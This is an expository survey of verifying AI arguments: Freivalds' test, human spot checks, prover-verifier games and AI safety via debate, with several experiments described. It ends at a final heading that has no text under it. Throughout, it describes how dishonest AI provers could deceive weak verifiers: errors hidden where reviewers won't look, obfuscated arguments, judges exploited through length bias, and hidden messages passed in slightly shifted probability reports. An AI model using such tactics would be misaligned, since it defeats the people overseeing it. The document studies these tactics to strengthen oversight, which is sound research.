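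In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalize mathematics in systems like Lean, but fear that rushing it would do lasting damage.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An overseer who needs to know only whether a theorem is true can rely on the kernels, once competent people have read the statement, and Tao's word "incomplete" should not worry her on that point. Understanding starts to matter when she wants to go beyond the theorem. A certificate covers only the formal statement, so if her problem differs from it in one assumption, she can't tell from the certificate whether the conclusion still holds, though she often could if she knew why the theorem is true.

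Readers can also get part of an explanation without reading the whole proof. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (Scardicchio and Sondhi, 2026) simulates the central construction of a demanding proof about disordered chains of quantum particles, using chains of up to 32 particles. The proof needs certain well-behaved regions to be rare but not too rare. The simulations were consistent with this, and the regions were six to seven orders of magnitude more common than the proof's conservative lower bound. This checks the proof's mechanism rather than its logic, and the paper suggests it as a more human-friendly test for AI proofs, including formally verified ones.

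The engineer's problem is unlikely to be of this kind. Lean could confirm that the reactor stays below its temperature limit under a given set of equations, but not that the coolant obeys those equations or that the metal's conductivity is what the AI says it is. Much of a safety argument consists of physical claims like these.

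## Checking small parts of a long argument

The engineer has no proof checker for her 180 pages, but she could check a few of them. How much that would tell her about the rest depends on the kind of claim. For some claims, a handful of random checks will expose nearly any error, but in others a single mistake can be somewhere she is unlikely to look, so a dozen passed checks are only weak evidence that the rest is correct.

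### A strong prover and a weak verifier

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover has unlimited computing power and can't be trusted. The verifier is honest but has little computing power, so it questions the prover over a number of rounds, using random choices, and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Soundness* sets a maximum on how often the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Completeness* sets a minimum on how often it accepts a true claim that the prover argues honestly. A protocol needs both, because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim or perfectly complete by accepting every claim.

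A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 shows how a weak verifier can catch a strong prover's errors. Suppose an AI claims that a matrix $C$ (a square grid of numbers) is the product of two others, $A$ and $B$. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, multiplying $A$ and $B$ the usual way takes about two billion additions and multiplications. The verifier instead picks a column $t$ of random zeros and ones, multiplies $B$ by $t$ and then $A$ by the result, and compares the answer with $C$ times $t$. If $C$ is correct, the two always match.

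Here is a small case with one wrong entry:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The 51 in $C$ should be 50. With $t = (0,1)$, the verifier gets $(22, 50)$ from $A$ and $B$ but $(22, 51)$ from $C$, and rejects. With $t = (1,0)$, both answers are $(19, 43)$, so the verifier misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of $t$ expose it.

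A wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/2, however small the error is. To see why, let $D = AB - C$, and suppose the entry of $D$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is not zero. The $j$-th entry of $Dt$ is $D_{jk}t_k$ plus terms that don't involve $t_k$. Switching $t_k$ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by $D_{jk}$, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes five rounds with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. Five rounds on the larger grids take about 30 million operations instead of two billion.

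The AI must commit to $C$ before the verifier picks $t$. If the AI could predict that the third number in $t$ would be zero, it could fill the third column of $C$ with nonsense and still pass the check.

### When the verifier is a person

In this theory, the verifier is a program that never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out which guarantees still hold when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes and gets tired.

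The main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. In each round, she draws one at random, such as that Lee's keynote and panel must not overlap, and asks the AI for the relevant entries. The check passes only if those entries match her own records and the requirement holds. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the check fails regardless of how the AI defends the schedule.

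The claim stays fixed, and if the AI revises the schedule, a new review begins. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. The organiser may ask the AI to explain itself, but explanations don't count towards acceptance. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI replied. This rule prevents an AI from gaining acceptance just by being persuasive.

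Each passed check earns credit according to how hard it was for a false claim to pass. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly. In the worst case every bungled check lets a false claim through, so the chance of a pass is at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$ after each pass. She accepts when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. $\bar{q}$ is 0.51 for Freivalds' test with a person who is right 98% of the time, so each pass nearly doubles the score. If $\delta$ is 5%, she needs a score of 20. The score is about 15 after four passes and about 29 after five, so she accepts after the fifth.

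The soundness theorem says that she will ever accept a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, even if the AI has unlimited computing power and adapts to everything she asks. The proof treats the score as money in a game. When the claim is false, each round multiplies her money by $1/\bar{q}$ with probability at most $\bar{q}$ and otherwise takes all of it, so on average it never grows. A player who starts such a game with 1 has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching 20. (As with the random test for primes, $\delta$ is not the chance that an accepted claim is false.)

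The completeness theorem covers true claims, and here the AI has to be honest. If it answers adequately with probability at least $a$ in each round, and $n$ passes are enough to reach the threshold within her budget of rounds, she accepts with probability at least $(ac)^n$. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent. For Freivalds' test with $c$ = 0.98 and an AI that always answers adequately, the bounds are:

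| Rounds | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

More checking therefore has a drawback that it doesn't have for a program, because each extra round is another chance for a mistake to get a correct answer rejected. If the organiser wants to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones, five is the only number of rounds that meets both targets under the bounds. If the AI also gives one inadequate reply in a hundred, the 90% falls to 86%, and no number of rounds meets both targets.

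The theorems take $q$, $c$ and $a$ as given. For Freivalds' test, $q$ comes from algebra. It is much harder to justify a value for $c$, because it has to hold after every possible dialogue, including one in which the AI gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. A 98% success rate averaged over many people would not establish this. Zhang and colleagues have not measured $c$, and some of their conclusions are sensitive to the guess. In one example, a person who multiplies two 20 by 20 matrices directly may accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time, while five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this to 3.3%. But the 6.2% depends on an assumed figure for mental load. If that figure were half as large, direct multiplication would meet the same targets.

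### Errors that stay in one place

Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and exactly one conflict. A random draw misses the conflict 19 times in 20, so even an organiser who never makes a mistake passes the bad schedule with probability $0.95^n$ after $n$ draws. This first drops below 5% at $n$ = 59. She could have checked all 20 requirements in about a third of the time and been certain. Even if she never draws the same requirement twice, she has to check 19 of the 20 to get the risk down to 5%. If she is right only 98% of the time, she needs 60 passed checks, and a schedule with no conflicts might pass them all only 30% of the time.

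An organiser will also want to check the parts she finds suspicious. The protocol allows this as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random draw and the AI can't tell whether a question was drawn at random or chosen by her, but then only the random draws supply guaranteed evidence. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for a schedule with 100 requirements, an organiser who is right 90% of the time and draws at random in a fifth of the rounds would need 1,663 passed checks.

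Partial checking works only if an error anywhere is likely to show up in a random check. A matrix product and a schedule are each correct only if every item on a long list is correct, but their errors are not equally easy to catch. Each round of Freivalds' test combines all the entries of $C$, so one wrong entry makes at least half of the possible checks fail, whereas one scheduling conflict makes only one check in 20 fail.

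Random consistency checks can reveal errors in a proof written in a carefully chosen format, as Sudan explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs*. Theorists have found a mechanical way to convert any formal proof into such a format without making it much longer. A single false step then causes inconsistencies almost everywhere, so a verifier who reads a few random symbols will probably notice. But the method needs a proof in a formal language, so it can't be applied directly to an argument written in English.

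If a 200-page argument contains one fatal error, equally likely to be on any page, a reviewer who reads 20 random pages has a one in ten chance of reading the page with the error. Her chances are worse if she reads only the 20 pages she can follow, because an AI with something to hide would put the error in the other 180. Random sampling is much better at catching frequent errors. If one page in ten were wrong, 29 random pages would include a bad one over 95% of the time, though she would still have to recognise the error.

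Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar boundary through theory. They study computations that call on human judgement along the way, such as deciding whether a long contract is sound by asking a person about each passage. Here the verifier is a program that should consult the person as rarely as possible. Other researchers had already proved that no interactive proof with a single prover can handle every computation of this kind, because the result may depend on every answer. This is one reason for the interest in debate, which adds a second, opposing prover. Chen and colleagues show that spot checks suffice if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Their most efficient protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. For a computation that tolerates a fraction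 $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers, it needs a number of spot checks roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many judgements the computation contains.

One suggestion is to make tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects well against careless judges, but it helps less when an argument needs all of its steps. With 180 steps and five people asked about each, there are 900 answers, and three wrong answers about the same step can still flip it. The result is therefore guaranteed only if fewer than one answer in 300 is wrong. The verifier would have to sample hundreds of answers, more than one per step, to check for an error rate that low.

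### Simulations with an AI as the verifier

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations of this kind of dialogue, with no human participants. The simulations build on a set-up from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). One AI answers a multiple-choice question and backs its answer with three to five small claims. A second AI accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, and the first may defend its answer or change it. The question is whether answers that the second AI accepts and the first never changed are right more often than the others.

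On 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 93.5% of the answers accepted without change were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. A pair of GPT models did about as well. For a Gemini pair, the gap was only 6.6 points and could have been due to chance. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend an answer it knew to be wrong, Haiku accepted 6% of the attempts, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, or 15%. The samples are small, and honest mistakes probably cluster on harder questions, but the results give no reason to think that honest mistakes are easier to catch than lies.

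The results were quite different on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and 73% of its right ones. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku lacked the subject knowledge to generate useful questions.

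The simulations don't test the theorems, because the AI verifier drew no random checks, kept no evidence score, and could accept an argument just because it sounded right. They show that cross-examination by a weaker judge often helps and sometimes fails completely, but they don't measure how reliably people would carry out the checks.

### Judges who saw one step each

An older experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020) did use people. It tested *factored evaluation*, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as evidence against each step. At least four judges rated every step, and the claim counted as true only if all its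 steps passed.

With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the method clearly got some useful information from the arguments. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and with another plausible choice, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read even when it was false.

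The mistakes are more instructive than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only these could reasonably accept the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation could convey it. The step looked fine in isolation, so checking more steps at random would not have helped. The engineer's twelve accurate citations have the same defect, since the problem is the material that the AI left out.

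In other cases the judges failed to notice that a step claimed slightly more than its evidence supported. Ought proposed larger trees with simpler steps, which should make such gaps easier to see. But if every step must pass, a larger tree also gives a true claim more chances to be rejected.

### Training an AI to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to change the argument instead of the way it is checked. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

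The researchers then turned the training into a game. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" prover and incorrect ones when it plays the "sneaky" prover. The verifier then trains again with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. The contractors, who had no part in the training, also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often.

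Training for readability as well as correctness lowered accuracy, an effect called the "legibility tax". The model trained for both got about 60% of the problems right, against 80% for the one trained only to be correct. The method also needs problems with known answers, so an overseer without them would have to hope that clear writing carries over from problems that have them. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious blunders, while later ones were sound except for one subtle flaw, the kind of error that spot checks are worst at finding.

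Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, seem to have removed the loss in accuracy, at least on a small scale. They train one model only to solve problems and a second, the "translator", to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answer. The solver's solutions were correct on 57.0% of the test problems and the translated ones on 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%. The models were small and the problems easy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation only has to reach the same answer as the original, so it may give different reasons from the ones the solver used.

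Without such training, stronger models don't reliably write reasoning that weaker ones can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models increasingly long portions of the written reasoning of 12 openly available models and measured how often they could finish the problem. The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in usefulness, though Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. More useful reasoning was also somewhat easier for weak models to verify in maths and logic, but the link was weaker where the reasoning depended on facts.

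## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Spot checks will probably miss a single fatal error in a long argument. In a *debate*, a second AI looks for the error and earns a reward for exposing it. The person only has to judge the point on which the two AIs finally disagree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, both AIs do best by being honest.

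### From a large claim to one disputed step

Suppose an AI called Alice says there are 26 prime numbers from 1 to 100. The right answer is 25. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but counting all the primes would take her too long. Alice must say how many of the 26 are in each half of the range. A second AI, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and so on.

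| Alice's claim | How she divides it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 primes from 1 to 100 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 51 to 100 |
| 11 primes from 51 to 100 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 76 to 100 |
| 5 primes from 76 to 100 | 2 up to 88, 3 above | 89 to 100 |
| 3 primes from 89 to 100 | 1 up to 94, 2 above | 95 to 100 |
| 2 primes from 95 to 100 | 1 up to 97, 1 above | 98 to 100 |
| 1 prime from 98 to 100 | 1 up to 99, 0 above | 98 and 99 |
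| 1 prime among 98 and 99 | 99 is prime, 98 is not | 99 |

The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not leave it out, because her numbers had to add up at every split. The judge did seven additions and one primality test. For a range up to $10^{24}$, 80 splits would be enough.

The method also works on a simulation like the engineer's, as long as it involves no randomness. Alice states the result after the last step and the result halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after 20 rounds they have narrowed a million steps down to one. The engineer can then check that step, but would need a separate debate on whether the AI's new method describes real coolant.

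A win for Bob gives the judge much better evidence than a win for Alice. When Bob wins, the judge has a proof that Alice's total was wrong, and she could show it to anyone. Suppose instead that Alice says the total is 25 and Bob objects anyway. The debate again ends at a single number, but Alice is right about it, and the judge has learned nothing directly about the other 99 numbers. She has reason to accept the total only if Bob would have found any error in it.

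The hope is that debates about everyday questions narrow down in a similar way, even though these questions have no totals that must add up. In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as she felt sure might have chosen Bali just because it sounded warmer, or Alaska before hearing that the passport could be expedited. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change her mind.

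### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the judge with a fast program $H$, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question $q$. On its own, $H$ can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI can show it evidence, it can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as what the factors of a large number are. With two AIs taking turns, Alice can win if

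$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until $H$ rules for her. If longer questions can have longer debates, this kind of debate covers every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The best first move depends on an astronomical number of possible games, but a single game between two perfect players shows who wins, and a novice can count the score.

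The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge is right about the last step. The program $H$ is right by definition, since its verdicts determine what counts as the right answer, but people make mistakes, some of them predictable. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A debater who knows of a step that people reliably get wrong has an incentive to steer the debate there.

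Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows basic logic could still see whether the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept, without knowing what the terms mean. The researchers expect this to make readers uneasy, and say only experiments can show whether people are good enough at judging inferences this way.

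The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a simple image classifier as the judge. An honest program and a lying one took turns revealing a total of six pixels from a handwritten digit, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In that version, the liar had to name a digit in advance. It did much better when it could change its answer during the game.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

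*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and offers remedies for several dishonest tricks. One trick is to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. The remedy is to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know what has been said in the debate since.

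One group of researchers studying debate found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps and neither debater knows which steps are false.

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly tell that she is wrong by running a Miller–Rabin test. To defend her claim, Alice divides the range of possible factors into a thousand parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and much of modern cryptography depends on that being hard. If he guesses, Alice divides the disputed part into another thousand parts, and he has to guess again. Bob won the debate about 26 primes because he knew the right count for each half, whereas here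 he knows only that the conclusion is wrong.

Bob can say there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The two cases look much the same to the judge, because any step she checks will be right in the sound argument and almost always right in the flawed one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with primes would really fool anyone, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Their physics debates were harder to dismiss because, as far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every question they had studied. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues as though it were true, and repeats. A debater with a wrong answer soon has a stock of plausible false claims to build on.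 The honest arguments were also long, with two reaching about 30 claims each when less than half written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to rule for the right side.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only when a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Spot checks have the same limit.

A modest response is to let the judge remain undecided. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities, so they could report low confidence when they learned little from a debate. Debate would then leave some questions unresolved but could still be useful for the rest, as long as judges notice when they are confused.

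### Protocols that exclude fragile arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because the human-readable version of a short AI computation can be far too long to produce.

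*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to dividing the argument but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named the right direction. A person judges the last claim.

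Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw inside that claim in the same way, his next estimate is off by at most 0.01. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she doesn't know where it is either.

Bob can try to defeat an honest Alice by giving low probabilities to many of her claims, so her argument has to be *stable*. This means that if each smaller claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing, where $\rho$ is a fairly small number.

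For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the worst case, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being wrong and the errors always combine to flip the result, so $\rho$ is 4. A derivation with 180 steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 180, because a chance of error of only 1 in 180 at each step can guarantee an error somewhere.

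Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also proved soundness without requiring stability, meaning that the estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover even if her argument is fragile. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, though the amount needed rises exponentially with the number of claims in each split. The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments whether or not they are correct. Rejecting them seems sensible when a conclusion depends on many imprecise human judgements, but it is a bigger loss in mathematics and engineering, where many correct arguments are long chains of steps.

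The original definition of stability contained a mistake that affected the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. In October, they and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In the new protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of her smaller claims and continue the debate there.

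Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a method. If the majority doesn't support it, Alice must have misdescribed at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

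Debate can greatly reduce the number of human judgements needed. If each claim divides into 99 smaller ones at each of three levels, the full tree ends in 970,299 claims. With $\rho$ equal to 4 throughout, one debate catches a lie with a chance of at least $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64, so 191 debates, each needing only one human judgement at the end, would catch it at least 95% of the time.

The new guarantees hold for each question, not just on average like the 2025 ones. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they relate to one another. An overseer using these protocols would have to ask for arguments that tolerate some error, such as several tests of the cooling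 system that are each unlikely to be wrong, instead of one long derivation.

### Learning what persuades the judge

All these results assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In training, debaters must learn this from the judge's verdicts, without being told the right answers. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues studied this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) and found that making the debaters compete is sometimes the wrong way to solve it.

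In one example, Alice and Bob debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. Alice gives an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the truth after the first argument, but agrees with whatever Bob says after the second. If Alice gives the right answer with the first argument, she wins every round whatever Bob does. This is Bob's worst case, so if he cares only about the worst case, agreeing with Alice is as good a strategy as any. But a quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob then agrees with her, she wins every round and never corrects herself.

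Scoring Bob only on the rounds he could have won solves the problem in this case, but not in every case. In another example, opposed debaters may still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

Wrong verdicts in debate can also cause more errors than wrong feedback in ordinary machine learning, where a learner's error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong feedback. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems on which a learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to $d$ for every wrong verdict from an imperfect one. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they would be in practice, but they cast doubt on the idea that a judge who is usually right is good enough.

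### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can usually ask it questions. Consultancy represents an overseer who takes advice from one AI that she has no reason to trust.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued the cases over three rounds, using relevant sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Debate improved both groups' accuracy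 by about seven points, while consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate.

The consultancies also give a rough idea of how persuasive the truth is when nobody argues back. Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded judges who started out wrong 75% of the time, while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges who started out right 51% of the time. An opponent helped to prevent the second kind of switch, with mainstream judges abandoning a correct answer in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies. Judges were overconfident in both settings, though less so after debates.

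In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It covered ten less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic airliners. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Their five experiments involved 507 people. In the basic debate condition, each person read one exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words.

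After debate, the share of judges who answered correctly rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, so the debates do seem to have corrected some false beliefs. The result is much weaker evidence that someone who has just read a debate can be relied on, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

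Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues put judges into small groups and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss a debate among themselves had no added benefit.

The debates affected AI judges differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs about the topics, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them.

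None of this directly tests whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, since an AI that has to defend a false statement may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues measured which answers four models consistently gave to 145 moral and other contested questions, then had the models argue both sides. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own answers. Yet when another AI compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those against the model's own answer as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. This suggests that a judge who rewards well-made arguments may favour the side that the debater doesn't believe. The judges were AIs and the questions had no agreed answers, so the study is at best indirect evidence about whether lying is harder.

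### Debate as a source of training rewards

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. Two studies in 2026 examined whether hearing a critic helps a weak AI judge give better rewards to a stronger model. Both used problems with known answers so the researchers could check the judge.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker AI judge whether it was correct. They tested the judge's verdicts but did not train a model on them. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with only the solver's defence, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The judge improved mainly because it accepted fewer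 wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no clear difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge took the criticism on trust, checking much less than it did without a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could easily make the same mistake with an articulate critic. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

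In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) When the judge saw only the solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and solver and critic divided the reward according to the judge's votes. Accuracy then held up for much longer. It peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

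This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or less. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. The limit prevented this, but it also leaves the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions would probably end with the critic exploiting the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which this happened even though the solver became more accurate.

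### True evidence with a second purpose

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose one debater, Alice, uses accurate evidence to prove that it is. She also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she chooses the evidence that suggests this over other evidence that would prove her case equally well. Her opponent, Bob, has no false statement to attack, and the debate isn't about maintenance.

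Debate works better in the engineer example than in the bridge example. The engineer's twelve citations were accurate but misleading about the claim in dispute, so a capable Bob would win by producing the other 988 measurements. In the bridge example, Bob gains nothing by correcting the impression Alice has created.

In September 2026, Holland and colleagues published a formal result about a version of debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step of a computation and Bob objects if it is too far off. Because Bob has to allow for some sampling error, Alice can shift all her reports slightly up to send the judge one message, or slightly down to send another, with little effect on her chance of winning. Over many steps, the transcript reveals a good deal about which message she chose. Letting Bob also object to a consistent shift over many recent steps partly fixes this. With 100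 steps, he can detect a shift about a tenth as large as he could in a single step, but the judge has more to check.

The theorem measures how much extra information reaches the judge. It shows that Alice can pursue another aim even when the reports are accurate and the verdict is correct. It doesn't show that the judge would draw a false conclusion from the extra information, and a slanted choice of true facts could be more or less harmful than the mathematics suggests.

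### What the judge still takes on trust

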